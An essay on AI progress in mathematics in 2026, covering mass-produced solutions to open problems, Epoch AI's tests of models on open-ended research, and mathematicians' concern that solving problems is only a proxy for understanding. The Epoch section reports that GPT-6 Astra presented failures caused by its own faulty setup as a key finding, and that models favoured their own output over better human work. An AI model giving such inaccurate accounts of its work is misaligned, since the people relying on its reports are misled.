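Gowers expected AI to solve many problems whose solutions would be harder to explain away, and it soon did. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A special talent for finding counterexamples therefore does not explain the AI results.

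The largest single release came from OpenAI on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. OpenAI described 63% of the results as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases. Only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples. Each result took on average the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

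One of the proofs concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros lie on a single line. The October proof, which required more than the standard procedure, showed for the first time that part of the strip surrounding this line contains none of them. The paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis, working with internal Claude models.

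Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), describes something close to far transfer in another reaction to the October release. His favourite trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He found the trick and two papers based on it in the model's solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". The papers may well have been in the model's training data, but it still had to identify them as relevant.

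### Research without a proof to check

Models have done less well at research in which nobody can specify in advance what counts as a correct answer. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work, including planning research projects, analysing data, designing graphics and drafting short articles. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees.

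The October round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). For a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. GPT-6 Astra could run an experiment but did not check whether its own setup might have caused the result.

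*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

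Even with an average of 82%, a single serious mistake can make a report useless, and the missed requirements may be the hardest ones. However, 100% is a standard Epoch sets for its staff, not a measured human average. A new employee might also miss some requirements, especially without knowing the organisation's habits.

Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) also tested whether models could invent a method for training AI that worked as well as one people had published but the models had never seen. In the published method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is a demanding test, because most human researchers would also fail to match a particular successful paper on request. Still, the models fell short even though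 the task had a clear measure of success, and models improve quickly on tasks with a clear goal, as they have on interactive games.

In a much larger study with similar results, 936 AI agents run by 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies, reviewing each other's work and sharing their code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the research was rigorous but needed human guidance.

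These results are compatible with the mathematical results. In the mathematical work, someone had already chosen the open problems and stated exactly what would count as a solution, and a model can often tell whether a step in a proof is valid. In Epoch's tests, the models had to decide which result mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic also produced many of the mathematical results with internal models, while Epoch tested public ones.

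### Whose understanding?

On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They argued that companies harm mathematics when they treat famous problems as a benchmark. In *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, Saunders (2026) summarises their complaint as being that the companies are optimising for the wrong thing.

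The declaration is mainly about what mathematicians understand, and it does not claim that models solve problems without understanding them. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze likewise said that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding when he welcomed the Leiden Declaration, a separate statement on AI in mathematics (Leiden University, 2026). The idea is older than these disputes. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

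A proof could therefore serve this goal badly even if the model understood it perfectly. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 October results could do many new things with them. He adds that this is a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well.

People can rarely solve a famous problem without understanding the subject, so for them a solution is a keystone, in the terms of Mancoridis and colleagues, and a good proxy for understanding. A solution may be a weaker sign in a model that can search for much longer and draw on far more of the literature. What the model can do with its idea afterwards would be better evidence.

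The unit distance proof shows what that might involve. The model used several primes, so its argument had to balance their number against the complexity of the number fields. After reading the proof, Sawin saw that a single prime was enough. He also worked out why the idea is hard to apply to the related problem of how few different distances a set of points can have. In that problem, a prime of size *p* improves the count by a factor of only 1 + 1/*p*, which is too small to make up for the more complicated number fields. Sawin's remarks show that he grasped both the principle and its limits. The model may have been capable of the same, but the proof alone does not show this.

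### Finding a principle and being told one

Success on open problems is also indirect evidence about learning from explanations. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture connected things it already knew from its training, including class field towers, without being prompted to do so. Unlike models in the tests with grammar books and invented rules, it was not given a new theory to use.

However, the model could explore at length, and companies have tried many problems and published the successes. OpenAI's full solutions in October covered about 6% of the problems it posed. In August, OpenAI, as quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, put the total cost of finding ten other results at about $2,000, but that figure covers only the problems on the list. Wood points out that the unit distance result does not show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong.

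Search cannot explain everything, though. In Gowers's terms, a thousand attempts can replace a hint of about ten bits, but a 40-bit hint would take about a trillion to replace. A model that needs only a few hours must be good at choosing which ideas to pursue. The original unit distance proof came from a single run, and people then helped to improve the presentation. A model must also apply each theorem under the right conditions, sometimes for more than a hundred pages. Checking software can reject a faulty argument, and 42% of the October results came with a complete computer-checked proof, but the software does not supply the ideas. It is hard to see how a model could produce such proofs without grasping, at least in practice, how the theorems work.

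The October release also contains a case closer to using newly supplied knowledge. One paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof depends on two other results from the same release. Those results were presumably too recent to be in the model's training data, so the model had to build on mathematics it could not have memorized. But a model also produced those two results, so the case does not show how well a model would learn from someone else's explanation.

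A direct test would use an unpublished theorem and an explanation of the idea behind it. Some models would get both, others only the statement of the theorem, and all would try a problem that requires the idea. Mathematicians from another field could take the same test. The difference in results between the two conditions would show how much each group had learned from the explanation.
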